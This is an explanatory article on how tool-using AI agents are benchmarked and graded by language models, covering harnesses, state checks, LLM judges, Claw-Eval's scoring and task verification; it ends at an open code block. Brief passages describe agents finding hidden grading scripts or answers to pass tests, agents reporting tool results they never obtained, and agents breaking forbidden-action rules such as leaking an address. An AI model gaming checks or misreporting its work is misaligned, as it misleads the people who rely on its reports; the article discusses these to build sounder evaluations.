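# End-to-end benchmarks for tool-using AI agents graded by language models

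## What is an end-to-end agent benchmark, and why let a language model grade it?

An end-to-end agent benchmark tests how well AI systems carry out tasks. It consists of a set of tasks, the tools for doing them, a working environment such as a shop's database or a folder of files, and rules for scoring what the system did. The systems tested, called agents, are large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that pursue a task by calling tools over several steps. Older tests of language models mostly involved scoring replies to questions. An agent can also issue refunds, edit files and send messages, so benchmark designers have to decide what counts as the result and how to inspect it. Many now leave part of that inspection to a second language model, known as an LLM judge.

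### The parts of a run

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that they opened the kettle from order 1182, do not like it and want a refund. The agent must look up the order, apply the refund policy and email the customer the decision. The order record shows that the kettle cost $80 and was delivered nine days ago. The policy allows returns within 30 days, but the shop keeps 10% of the price if the customer has opened the box. The agent should therefore refund $72 and send an email that gives the amount and explains the deduction.

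A language model only produces text, so to look up the order it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as `get_order(order_id="1182")`. The software around the model, called the harness or scaffold, runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next call. The tools are often provided by MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a common interface, the Model Context Protocol. This lets a benchmark author connect one order database to many agents.

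Yehudai, Eden and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents*, define an agent as a model plus its harness, so a score measures the two together. The harness can cause serious errors. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, describes one that ended the run as soon as the model wrote a final answer, even if the same message contained a tool call. The call never ran, so the answer was not based on its result.

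The trajectory is the full sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results in one run. For the kettle, a good one might have four calls: fetch the order, fetch the policy, issue the refund, and send the email. The environment state is the data at a given moment, most importantly when the agent stops. In this example, it includes the order record, the list of refunds and the outbox. What the agent says in the trajectory can differ from the environment state. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that ends by saying it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

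### One call or the whole job

A benchmark of single function calls tests one step of this job. It gives the model the customer's message and a list of tools, and checks that the model asks for order 1182 with the right function. The best-known example is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured breakdown of the function and its arguments, and matches that against a reference. The leaderboard has since added longer tasks. According to *LoopTool* (2025), its third version has 3,951 single-turn cases and 1,000 multi-turn ones, and checks the state of the underlying system after each turn of the multi-turn cases.

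Success on single tool calls is a poor guide to success on whole jobs. Patil and colleagues found that leading models excel at single-turn calls but still have trouble with memory and long-horizon reasoning. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) similarly finds that the remaining gap is in work that runs over several turns, changes data, or requires the agent to hold back. In *When Better Turns Do Not Make Better Agents* (2026), a study of customer-support agents, fine-tuning (extra training on examples) made models better at predicting the next action when the test supplied a correct history. But when the models had to work from their own history, none completed a workflow that required tools. The study covers a single company's support domain, and its replay accepted only the exact reference calls, so the true completion rate may be higher than zero.

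This is partly because mistakes carry forward. Gurram intercepted the first tool call of a run and swapped one argument for a wrong but valid value, such as a different city. Across 1,085 pairs of runs on seven models, the share of wrong results was 52.4% without the swap and 74.5% with it. For example, an agent that fetches order 1128 instead of 1182 can make three flawless calls afterwards and still refund the wrong purchase. In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) describe how the field has generally moved from checking the form of function calls to measuring success on the whole task.

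### Three ways to grade the refund

The most direct way to grade an agent is to compare the final environment state with a target. Once the agent stops, a coded check (a fixed program that calls no model) verifies that there is exactly one new refund, of $72, on order 1182. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for customer-service tasks, with a language model playing the customer. The conversation can go any way, as long as the final database is identical to the target.

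Checking the end state works only if the author can reset and inspect the environment and the task has a single right end state. Meeting the second condition takes a lot of work. Yao and colleagues rewrote their instructions after trial runs, then ran each retail task more than 40 times and looked into every task with few or no successes. Even so, *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese benchmark built on τ-bench, reports that the revised original still contains tasks that no agent can solve or that have no fixed correct outcome. A state check also misses anything that leaves no mark in the data it compares. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could break the shop's policy by issuing a return without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. An agent that refunds $72 and then sends a rude or muddled email could also pass if the check covers only the list of refunds.

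Answer matching compares the agent's words with a reference. For the kettle, a program might search the email for "72". τ-bench uses this method as a second condition, requiring the agent's replies to contain certain strings, such as a sum the customer asked about. The method needs a short answer with only one correct form, or a few that the author can list. It ignores how the agent reached the answer, and differences in wording can lead to wrong grades. A search for "72" would pass an email that refuses to refund "the $72 you might have expected" and fail one that promises seventy-two dollars.

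Grading against a reference also depends on the reference being an answer. Gurram examined a benchmark whose stored references only described the task ("Event deleted"). On the same 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under a loose text match with those references and 5.6% under a program that checked the calls, their arguments, the resulting state and the values in the answer.

The remaining option is to use an LLM judge. The benchmark gives a language model instructions and some record of the run, and the model decides, for example, whether the email explains the 10% deduction correctly. Benchmarks usually split this question into rubric items, which are criteria graded separately. A judge can grade tasks that have no single right answer, but it needs clear criteria. Anthropic adds that a judge's grades need calibration against human graders and can vary from one call to the next. A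 judge also has access only to what is in its prompt, so it cannot establish from the email alone that the $72 left the shop's account.

Benchmark authors can combine these methods in what is known as hybrid grading. Anthropic's guide sketches a test for a refund much like this one. A state check confirms that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, a tool-call check confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded at most $100, and a judge grades empathy, clarity and whether the reply is based on the policy the agent fetched. The guide also warns against requiring a fixed sequence of calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that nobody anticipated. These two pieces of advice conflict slightly, because some rules, such as asking for confirmation before issuing a refund, govern the steps an agent takes, and a grader that ignores those steps cannot enforce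 them.

### False passes and false fails

Any of these graders can be wrong in two directions. The usual yardstick is the verdict of human reviewers on the same work.

| | Human reviewers pass the work | Human reviewers fail the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader passes it** | Correct pass: the agent refunds $72 and explains the deduction | False pass: the email promises $72, but the agent never issued the refund, and the grader looked only at the email |
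| **Grader fails it** | False fail: the agent refunds $72 and writes "seventy-two dollars", and the grader searched for "72" | Correct fail: the agent refunds the full $80, and the state check finds the wrong amount |

A grader that fails correct answers can lower a model's score substantially. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. Anthropic reports that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…", and that other tasks were ambiguous or impossible to reproduce exactly. After those faults were fixed and the model was run in a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Because the harness also changed, grading errors don't account for the whole 53-point gain. In another case, the same model failed a task because it found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected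 solution.

The human column also needs some care, because human verdicts are a sound standard only when the annotators can see the evidence. Gurram compared the checking program with the majority verdict of three annotators on 85 runs, and they disagreed on 18. By the definition above, the program had produced 5 false passes and 13 false fails. Gurram then recomputed what the tools should have returned, and the results supported the program in 16 of the 18 cases and left two ambiguous. In eight of them, the agent had run no tool at all and had described a plausible result instead. Gurram both built the program and settled the disputes, which is a reason for some caution, but the cause of the disagreements is clear enough, since the annotators had only the task descriptions to compare against.

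False passes and false fails offset each other in a benchmark's average. If a grader makes ten of each in 100 runs, the pass rate is exactly right even though twenty grades are wrong.

### Where the methods came from

All of these methods took their present form within about a year. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), one of the founding benchmarks for state checks, set 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, a discussion forum and other kinds of website. Many earlier environments had compared the text of an agent's actions with a reference sequence, which penalises agents that reach the same goal by a different route. *WebArena* instead used programs that inspect the sites' databases and pages. It also used a language model for a small part of the grading. For tasks that ask a question, it had three kinds of answer match. The first required an identical answer, the second required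 the answer to contain certain text, and the third used GPT-4 to check whether two answers meant the same thing, so that "2h58min" could match "2 hour 58 minutes".

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) does not use model graders. Its 466 questions require web browsing, file reading and similar work, but each has one short answer, such as the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial. Mialon and colleagues argued that a judge has to be stronger than the model it grades, which leaves no judge for the newest model. This argument is strongest when grading is as hard as doing the task, and they note that checking an answer is often quicker than deriving it. Each question took about two hours of annotator time. Two further annotators answered every question independently, and only 68% of the questions survived unchanged. τ-bench, released in June 2024, also relies on slow, careful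 task writing to make grading fast.

LLM judging developed separately, in the testing of chatbots. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, one of which asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii. Nobody can write a useful reference answer for that. A rule-based grading program would be extremely hard to devise, and standard measures of word overlap don't work. Human graders do, but they are slow and expensive. So Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the answers and compared its verdicts with thousands of human votes. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. Others had used models as graders before, but this was the first systematic study.

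The MT-Bench paper also reported failures. In a small test on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. Applying the 80% figure to agents would also require further evidence. The MT-Bench judge was given all of a chatbot's work, which was its reply. An agent's email about a kettle is only part of its work, and a judge can't confirm the refund by reading the email.

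Benchmark designers turned to language models as judges anyway because they wanted to set tasks that a program can't fully grade. Suppose the shop asks for a report on why customers return kettles, or for a web page that explains the returns policy. Two good reports may not share a sentence. A program can confirm that the page exists and its links work, but not that a customer would find it clear. Anthropic observes that what counts as a comprehensive or well-sourced research report depends on its purpose, that experts disagree about it, and that the source material keeps changing. Advice is also hard to grade because a good adviser asks questions first, so the facts differ from one conversation to the next.

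A benchmark author can avoid these problems by setting only tasks with one correct result, but this narrows the benchmark and distorts the tasks. Mialon and colleagues admit that some of their questions sound unnatural because they need so much detail to rule out a second answer, and that a real user would ask something vaguer. Human graders would remove the restriction, but few groups could afford them for long. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose 300 tasks include web pages and professional consultations, tested up to 14 models three times on each task, for a total of about 11,000 runs. It used coded checks for objective conditions and an LLM judge for qualities such as coherence and visual fidelity. Yehudai and colleagues say that, in general, grading against references is precise and reproducible, while LLM judges are more flexible but somewhat less reliable.

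## What happens between the task file and the score?

A Claw-Eval run has three phases. During setup, the benchmark's software builds a workspace for the agent. During execution, the agent works on the task. During judging, after the agent has stopped, the software brings in the grading material, examines what the agent did and computes a score between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues report that an average run took about three and a half minutes.

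All 300 tasks go through the same phases, although the work varies a lot:

| Group | Tasks | What the agent does | What the grader examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 161 | Handles email, schedules, customer records and similar office work, or analyses files | Service logs, the final state, or both |
| Multimodal | 101 | Answers questions about videos (52 tasks) or documents and images (22), or writes code that produces web pages, animations and video clips (27) | The answers and the finished files |
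| Multi-turn dialogue | 38 | Advises a simulated client on science, social science or business | The conversation |

### Setup

Each task's definition specifies the instruction, the tools and the starting data. The software uses it to start a fresh Docker container, which is an isolated environment with its own files and programs, and any mock services the task needs. These stand in for real systems such as an email account or a customer database. The kettle refund would need an order system containing order 1182, a refund service and an outbox. From the start, each service logs the requests it receives. The container holds no reference answers, grading scripts or verification tools.

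Mock services let benchmark designers start every run from the same data, log every request and make a call fail on purpose. But a mock inbox is likely to be simpler and tidier than a real one. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) prioritizes realism by running its 60 tasks in a live copy of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with a real browser, email and calendar. This makes the benchmark more dependent on outside services. For example, before running the full set, users have to download three videos from YouTube, which sometimes requires a login.

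Claw-Eval's tasks and graders are public, so other groups can run the same procedure. EvalScope, a separate evaluation toolkit, uses Ye and colleagues' own runner and graders from a fixed version of the code. Fixing the version matters because a small change to a grader can change scores even if the tasks stay the same.

### Execution

The agent has the same eleven tools in every task. One runs shell commands, three read, write and edit files, and two search through files. Another three search the web, fetch pages and take screenshots of them, and the last two open media files and download files. Each task also adds tools for its own mock services. In the kettle example, these would look up orders, issue refunds and send email.

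In the dialogue tasks, the agent also has to question a client, played by a language model, who has a hidden goal and withholds important facts until the agent asks about them. One client is an associate professor of educational psychology who has a paper due in three weeks, a puzzling warning from a statistics program, and some mistaken beliefs about what the warning means.

While the agent works, the harness records its tool calls and their results in a trace stored outside the container, where the agent can't see it. Every model runs in the same harness, which has no prompts or retry rules written for particular models. This makes models easier to compare, but their scores still depend on the harness. When Ding and colleagues ran their 60 tasks in four harnesses, the model MiMo V2 Pro scored 29.9% in Claude Code and 48.1% in Hermes Agent.

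Li, Li and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *ClawEnvKit*, a system that uses language models to generate tasks in the style of Claw-Eval. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,040 generated tasks in eight full harnesses and in a basic loop that they credit to Claw-Eval. The model scored 53.3% in the basic loop and 69.0% in the best harness. Models might therefore do better on Claw-Eval's own tasks with a more elaborate harness.

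### Keeping the answers away from the agent

An agent that can run shell commands can search every file in its container. If a grading script there contained the line `expected_refund = 72`, a single search would find it, and the agent could issue the right refund without reading the policy. This could happen without intent to cheat, since looking through the available files is often a sensible way to start a task.

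Claw-Eval avoids this by copying the grading scripts and reference answers into the container only after the agent stops. The scripts can then open the files the agent made, display its web pages and run tests on them. Ding and colleagues do the same in their live environment, so the precaution doesn't depend on mock services.

Adding the grading scripts late hides them from the agent only within a single run. Because the tasks and graders are public and the agent has web tools, it could in principle find them online. Li and colleagues prevent this by running their containers without internet access, which also rules out tasks that need the live web. The grading scripts may also be vulnerable because they run in a container that the agent was free to change. If the agent has replaced a program that a script relies on, adding the script late doesn't help. The trace and the service logs are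 safer because the agent can't reach them.

### Three records of the same run

Graders can use the execution trace, the services' audit logs and a snapshot of the final state. These sources overlap, but each contains something the other two lack.

The trace shows what the agent read and wrote, and in what order. Suppose the shop's refund policy is a file in the container. One agent could read the file and another could guess the 10% deduction, and both could send the same refund request and leave the same data behind. Only the trace would show that the second agent never read the policy.

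The audit log shows which requests reached a service, and with what details. A call can appear in the trace without ever reaching the service, as with the harness that Gurram found was discarding tool calls. If an agent writes and runs a short program that sends 50 emails, the trace may show one shell command while the email service's log shows 50 requests. Work that the agent only describes doesn't appear in the log, so the agent gets no credit for it. Li and colleagues grade from server-side logs for this reason. These logs also let them use one grader for all their harnesses, which connect to the services in three different ways but produce the same log entries.

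The snapshot shows what the agent left behind, including its files and the results of any tests the grading scripts ran on them. It matters most when the product is visual. In one Claw-Eval task, the agent watches a video of a home and draws a floor plan. The trace contains the code for the drawing, but it is hard to tell from code whether the sofa is in the right room, so the judge grades the finished image. In the run Ye and colleagues describe, the agent included eight of nine objects but got only four of ten positions right.

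Few tasks need all three records. Graders of the general tasks use the logs, the snapshot or both. Graders of the dialogue tasks need only the conversation, because the agent's work consists of its questions and advice.

### From rubric items to a score

The grader first calculates how much of the task the agent completed. The 300 tasks have 2,159 rubric items, or about seven each. A coded check or an LLM judge scores each item, and the weighted scores add up to a completion score between 0 and 1.

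In one video task, for example, the agent had to find the moment when a person operates a machine beside a white wall, then crop a frame to centre a passing subject, in this case a dog. Finding the moment had a weight of 0.4. The correct interval ran from 303 to 305 seconds and the agent answered 304 to 307, so the intervals overlapped for one of the four seconds they covered together, which gave a score of 0.25. The crop had a weight of 0.5, and the judge gave it 0.5 because the dog was visible but partly cut off and too far to the upper right. The remaining 0.1 was for producing an image file at all, which the agent did. Completion was therefore 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.45.

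Completion is one of three parts of the final score:

**score = safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × robustness)**

A run passes if it scores at least 0.75.

Robustness measures how well the agent copes when its tools fail. The benchmark can make each call to a mock service fail with a set probability. Of these injected errors, 35% are rate-limit errors, 35% are server errors, and 30% are delays of two to four seconds. Robustness is the share of affected tool types from which the agent later got a successful response, however many tries it took. If no errors occurred, robustness is 1. Problems such as outdated or contradictory data don't count here, because they are written into the tasks and scored under completion or safety.

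Safety is 0 if the agent does something the task forbids and 1 otherwise. Across the benchmark, 86 tasks declare a total of 125 forbidden actions, and coded checks search for them in the tool calls and audit logs. The other 214 tasks declare none, so their safety score is always 1, whatever the agent does.

Suppose the kettle task gives a weight of 0.5 to refunding $72, 0.4 to explaining the deduction by email, and 0.1 to adding a note to the customer's record. The refund tool and the note tool both return errors. The agent tries the refund again and succeeds, but gives up on the note. It completes everything else, so completion is 0.9. It recovers from errors in one of two tool types, so robustness is 0.5. The score is 1 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.82, which is a pass. If the agent had done something forbidden, the score would be 0.

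In this example, the missing note takes 0.08 off the score through completion and another 0.10 through robustness. The penalty for failing to recover from a minor tool's error can therefore be larger than the penalty for not completing the work the tool was for.

### What it takes to pass

Ye and colleagues turned error injection off for their main results. With no errors to recover from, robustness is always 1, so every safe run gets 0.2 points regardless of how much of the task it completes. A safe run can therefore reach the passing score of 0.75 with a completion score of only 0.6875, since 0.8 × 0.6875 + 0.2 = 0.75. The published breakdowns of individual runs follow this arithmetic. For example, the video run had no tool errors and received full marks for robustness, which raised its score from 0.36 to 0.56.

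In the main results, an agent therefore passes if it earns a little over two-thirds of the available credit. On a task with seven equally weighted items, it can fail two completely and still pass. In the kettle task, an agent that refunds the right amount but earns only half the credit for its email and skips the note has completion of 0.7, and passes. An agent that wrongly refunds the full $80 but does everything else well has completion of 0.5, and fails. If the author had given the refund a weight of 0.3, the second agent would also pass. So an agent can pass despite a serious mistake, depending on the weights. τ-bench avoids this by requiring the final database to match exactly, but it gives no credit for partial work.

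*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, has an intermediate solution in which task authors can mark a criterion as a blocker. If the agent fails a blocker, its score can't exceed a limit the author set for the task. If the correct refund were a blocker and the limit were 0.5, the agent that paid out $80 couldn't pass, but it would still get some credit for a good email.

The automatic 0.2 also makes weak models look better than they are, because an agent that did nothing would score 20%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 81.3% on the general tasks, about twice Nemotron 3 Super's 41.7%. If no run broke a safety rule, these averages correspond to completion of about 77% and 27%, so Sonnet's completion was nearly three times as high.

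When error injection is on, the agent has to deal with the errors and may also have to complete more of the task to pass. With robustness of 0.5, it needs completion of 0.8125, and with robustness of 0 it needs 0.9375. Some of the drop in pass rates under injection could therefore come from the scoring formula, even where the agent completed just as much of the task.

The robustness term may not distinguish between models. Li and colleagues use the same weights and make 25% of calls fail, yet every model and harness they tested scored 100.0 for robustness. Perhaps all of these agents retry until the tool works, or perhaps the measure misses failed recoveries. Either way, the term gave every safe run the same 0.2 points, just as it does when there are no errors.

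The 0.75 pass mark is a convention. *Claw-Eval-Live* (2026), a related benchmark with 105 tasks, requires a completion score of 0.80, which would be 0.84 under Claw-Eval's formula for a run with no errors. *ClawTrack* (2026) keeps the 0.75 mark, but its grader also scores each step on qualities such as efficiency and whether the agent checked its results, and a run passes only if this process score also reaches 0.60.

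Ye and colleagues tested whether their choices affect the ranking of models, using Kendall correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. When they moved the pass mark between 0.70 and 0.80, the correlation for the ranking by consistent passes stayed at 0.89 or above. This is useful evidence because that range of pass marks covers completion requirements from 0.625 to 0.75.

They also varied the weight on completion between 0.5 and 1, and the correlation for average scores stayed at 0.93 or above. This result is less informative if it comes from runs without injected errors. When robustness is always 1, changing the weight rescales the scores of all safe runs in the same way, so it can't change their order. The ranking can change only because of runs that scored zero for safety.

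### Should one violation cancel the whole score?

Suppose an agent handles the kettle refund perfectly but also emails the customer's home address to the manufacturer, which the task forbids. If safety were an ordinary part of the score worth 20%, the agent would still get 0.80, enough to pass Claw-Eval. Multiplying by safety instead gives a score of 0, so good work can't make up for the leak. *ClawTrack* uses the same rule on the grounds that safety is not negotiable once people put an agent to real use. *ClawBench* is closer to the 20% design, since it counts avoiding destructive commands as part of a 20% behaviour score, together with planning and progress updates.

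The main objection to scoring every violation 0 is that violations differ in seriousness. Leaking an address is worse than sending a harmless internal message without permission, but both would score 0 if the task forbade them. *ClawProBench* (2026) instead multiplies the score by 0.7 for minor violations, by 0.2 for one major violation, and by 0 for a critical violation or several major ones.

The sliding scale would raise some of Claw-Eval's average scores, but no run with a violation would pass. Even a perfect run would score only 0.7 after a minor violation, which is below the pass mark. Someone would also have to decide how serious each violation is, and reasonable people could disagree about that, whereas Claw-Eval's rule requires only a decision about what to forbid.

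Another objection is that an all-or-nothing rule magnifies grading errors, since an agent scores 0 if a check wrongly detects a violation. The risk depends on what the check looks for. Li and colleagues also give a score of 0 if certain prohibited words appear in the agent's output, so an agent could conceivably fail for using such a word while explaining why it refused a request. Claw-Eval checks tool calls and logs for forbidden actions, which leaves less room for misunderstanding. But an action that no rule mentions goes unpunished, so a safety score of 1 shows only that the agent broke none of the listed rules.

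Multiplying also hides why a model scored badly. On the tasks generated by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 completed slightly more of the work than the much smaller GPT-5-nano (49.7% against 48.9%). Its overall score was lower (52.4% against 54.9%) because it scored 87.3% on safety, while GPT-5-nano scored 93.3%. Someone who saw only the overall scores might conclude that Opus was less capable. Li and colleagues avoid this problem by publishing the safety results separately, as does *ClawProBench*. The main results for Claw-Eval give each model's average score and two pass rates, but no separate figure for safety.

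How much this matters depends on how often agents break the rules. Ye and colleagues detected 27 safety violations in more than 2,000 Claw-Eval runs by five models, so scoring the runs with violations as zero would have lowered the average by about one point. That is small, but the top two models on the general tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, are only 0.7 points apart, so a few more violations by one of them could decide which comes first.

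## Who writes the tasks, and what does human verification guarantee?

Scores depend on the quality of the tasks and rubrics, however carefully designers combine the parts of a score. If the kettle task misstated the return period, or its rubric left out the email, every score on it would be misleading. Ye and colleagues call all 300 Claw-Eval tasks "human-verified". Other designers generate tasks with language models or rebuild them from records of real work, and each method introduces different errors.

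### What Claw-Eval's reviewers check

A Claw-Eval task goes through three stages. First, an author picks the ability to test, writes the instruction and drafts a scoring plan. The second stage is setting up the mock services and files and turning the plan into rubric items. Finally, a second author reviews the instruction, environment and rubric for mistakes, gaps and leaked answers, and the team tries the task on several frontier models. The trial runs should show that the environment works, that the rubric separates good work from bad, and that the task is neither trivial nor practically impossible. The team revises or removes tasks that fail these checks. Fifty of the 300 tasks came from older benchmarks and kept their original prompts and scoring criteria.

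A second reader should catch a contradictory instruction or a missing file, and trial runs should catch a service that crashes. But nothing in the process requires a person to complete the task. If every model fails, the task may be very hard or it may be broken, and the surest way to find out is for someone to do it. GAIA had people answer its questions, and about a third of the questions were revised or removed. Even heavy use of trial runs can miss faults. τ-bench used many of them, and later users still found unsolvable tasks in it.

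Ye and colleagues also audited their rubrics. Two people examined 180 tasks that rely at least partly on an LLM judge. For each one they read the task, the full rubric and the evidence available to the grader, then answered three yes-or-no questions. These are the shares of tasks that got a yes:

| Question | General (100 tasks) | Multimodal (50) | Dialogue (30) | All (180) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
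| Does the rubric match the ability the task is meant to test? | 95.0% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| Does it cover the main conditions for success? | 98.0% | 92.0% | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Does it rely only on evidence the grader has? | 98.0% | 94.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% |

Of the 180 tasks, 10 failed the first question, 7 the second and 5 the third. Some may have failed more than one, so between 10 and 22 tasks (6% to 12%) had at least one fault. Ye and colleagues describe the faults as borderline, such as unclear rules for partial credit. All models are graded with the same rubrics, so a few weak rubrics won't necessarily change the ranking. Still, these tasks had gone through review, so a "human-verified" task can have a faulty rubric.

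The benchmark team's audit of its own work is evidence that the rubrics aren't careless, since the auditors checked well over half the benchmark and reported faults. But Ye and colleagues don't say whether the auditors had written or reviewed any of the tasks themselves. This matters because someone who knows what an author meant can easily read that meaning into a vague instruction. They also don't report how often the two auditors agreed before discussing their answers, which would show how clear-cut the judgments were.

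The questions auditors are asked also limit what verification can guarantee. An auditor can confirm that a rubric fits the task's stated purpose without knowing whether anyone would want the task done, whether it is solvable, or whether the tools work. An outside team could check more of this by attempting a sample of the tasks, and any group could do so for Claw-Eval because its tasks and graders are public.

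### A thousand tasks written by people

Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, had people write all 1,000 tasks in its MCP-Atlas benchmark. The tasks run on 36 real MCP servers with 220 tools, and most need three to six tool calls. In each task, the agent has access to 10 to 25 tools, including 5 to 10 plausible ones it doesn't need.

The task writers followed three rules: a model must not be able to answer from memory, the correct answer must not change over time, and there must be only one correct outcome. To keep answers from changing, Scale AI loads fixed data into tools that store information, such as databases and document folders. These rules prevent common faults at the writing stage, but "human-authored" means only that people wrote the tasks, not that anyone else checked them.

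One published task shows how hard the third rule is to follow. A user wants the abstract of a 2024 paper on advertising, plus the start date and locality of "our campaign with the biggest engagement rate" in a certain period. Three campaigns in the database tie at 15%, and the reference answer requires all three. An agent that names just one is likely to fail, because even with full marks for the paper and half marks for the date and locality, it would earn 60% of the credit, and the pass mark is 75%. GPT-5 mentioned all three and passed.

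The user asked for one campaign, so an agent that gives one of the three tied campaigns has arguably done what the user wanted, though it's also reasonable to want an assistant to notice the tie. A second reader might have asked the task's author whether the tie was a deliberate trap or an accident in the data.

### Tasks that models write

Writing tasks by hand is slow. Li and colleagues estimate about two hours per Claw-Eval task, or 208 hours for the 104 tasks in an early version. Their own system generated 1,040 tasks in 18 hours for about $80 in model fees. At that price, a benchmark can cover many more situations and its designers can replace the tasks whenever they like, but checking the generated tasks is difficult.

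In *MCP-BENCH*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's o4-mini write 104 tasks for 28 live MCP servers. The model first looked for chains of tools in which one tool's output could serve as another's input, such as a search that returns paper IDs and a tool that fetches a paper by its ID. It then wrote tasks around those chains. An automatic filter rated each task from 1 to 10 and discarded any that scored below 9 for solvability or below 5 for practical usefulness. The surviving tasks were rewritten as vaguer requests that named no tools and listed no steps but kept any numbers the agent would need. Finally, people checked whether the tasks were realistic, whether an agent could carry them out, and whether the chains made sense.

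The vague rewriting makes the tasks more natural, since real customers don't list the tools they want an assistant to use. But the judge receives the original detailed version, which the agent never sees. If the rewriting drops a requirement, the judge may mark the agent down for not meeting it. And because o4-mini is also the default judge, it could repeat a misinterpretation from writing a task when it grades the work.

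Li and colleagues rely on automatic checks throughout. Their validator, which is partly a program and partly a language model, tests three things:

- **Format:** all fields are present, the scoring weights add up to 1, and no safety rule forbids an action that the scoring requires.
- **Coverage:** every action, object and constraint in the original request appears somewhere in the task.
- **Feasibility:** the task makes sense. One call to a language model looks for problems such as an instruction to fetch tomorrow's emails.

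If a task fails, the system retries up to three times and then drops it. The format check would catch a kettle task that both required and prohibited a refund. But one model call is weak evidence that a task is solvable, because a model can easily fail to detect that a needed record is missing from the data.

Li and colleagues compared their generated tasks with Claw-Eval's on three measures that need no human annotation. All tasks in both sets were valid, but this is guaranteed for the generated ones because the system discards invalid tasks. An LLM judge rated the generated tasks higher for clarity (3.54 against 3.38 out of 5) and for coherence, meaning that the instruction, tools and scoring fit together (0.59 against 0.51 out of 1). From this they conclude that their tasks match or exceed human-written ones.

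The coherence comparison doesn't support that conclusion. The generated tasks list their scoring rules openly, while Claw-Eval's are in grading code that the judge couldn't inspect, as Li and colleagues point out. So the judge could check whether the instructions matched the scoring only in the generated tasks. They also argue that incoherence is a fault specific to automatic generation, because human authors control all the parts of a task together. If so, a measure that gives human-written tasks the lower score is probably measuring something else. The clarity ratings are fairer, but a model may prefer the way models write. A better test would be to have people attempt a sample from each set and count the tasks that prove unclear or impossible.

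### Tasks from real work

People and models that write tasks have to guess what users want from agents. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALCLAWBENCH*, instead started from 450,766 logged model calls by people using OpenClaw at work. They grouped the calls into 110,170 sessions, 76,155 of which gave the agent tools. Removing automatic messages, vague requests, duplicates and anything without a checkable result left 5,260 sessions. From these they built 414 candidate tasks and released 281.

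A session needs work before it can serve as a task, since a request like "now fix the other one too" may refer to a file on the user's own computer. Lv and colleagues rebuilt the files and settings that each request depended on, rewrote the request so that it made sense alone, and wrote a program to check the result. They then ran agents on the drafts to expose problems such as missing context, hints in the wording, or checks that were too lenient. They repaired a fault only if the original session showed what the user had meant. A manual review rejected 133 of the 414 candidates (32%) as ambiguous, unstable, impossible to reproduce or otherwise poor.

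That is close to the share of GAIA questions that were changed or removed after checking. The two figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that a thorough check of draft tasks should find a lot to fix. Ye and colleagues don't say how many drafts they revised or removed, so readers can't tell how strict their review was.

Privacy needs a separate check because work sessions can contain names, passwords and company files. Lv and colleagues had people review every task, then audited all 281 finished packages and found no remaining personal details or credentials.

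To check how realistic their tasks were, Lv and colleagues compared the mix of task types in several benchmarks, including their own, with the mix in their logs. They used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical mixes and 1 for mixes with nothing in common. Their own tasks scored 0.146 and Claw-Eval's scored 0.335. Because they had built their tasks from those logs, they repeated the comparison with later sessions they had not used to build tasks. The gap widened, with their tasks scoring 0.120 and Claw-Eval's 0.402.

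But all the users worked for the organization that ran this OpenClaw system, and they mostly wanted help with code, files and data. A benchmark that also tests video analysis and legal advice will differ greatly from that mix, and may be closer to what other people want. Lv and colleagues say that they measured closeness to one group of users.

The filtering removed requests that call for taste or judgment, as well as many that depend on private services, passwords or a graphical interface. The remaining tasks come from real sessions, but they cover only work that a program can check.

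### Renewing the tasks

A fixed set of tasks can become outdated as people's needs change, so *Claw-Eval-Live* is designed to be renewed regularly. Each release is a fixed, dated set of tasks, so that models can be compared fairly, but the next release is based on fresh evidence of demand. The current release used the 500 most popular skills on ClawHub, a public collection of add-ons for OpenClaw, as that evidence.

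The designers group skills that serve similar goals into workflow patterns, such as preparing a meeting from several sources, and then group the patterns into families. They weight each family by its share of total popularity. If email skills account for 20% of total popularity, the email family gets about a fifth of the initial task ideas. The designers turn these ideas into working tasks, try them on pilot models, and keep those that run reliably and produce different scores for different models. They selected 105 of the 157 candidates that remained.

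Popularity is a rough guide to demand. People may download a skill and never use it, and the most popular skills may not be the ones that matter most at work. The weights also have limited influence on which tasks are finally chosen, because the selection only has to include at least one task from each family.

The selection itself is an optimization problem. The designers list the leading pilot models in an expected order, from best to worst. A candidate task earns a point for each pair of models that it leaves in this order, with ties counting as in order. They then choose the set of tasks with the most points:

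```
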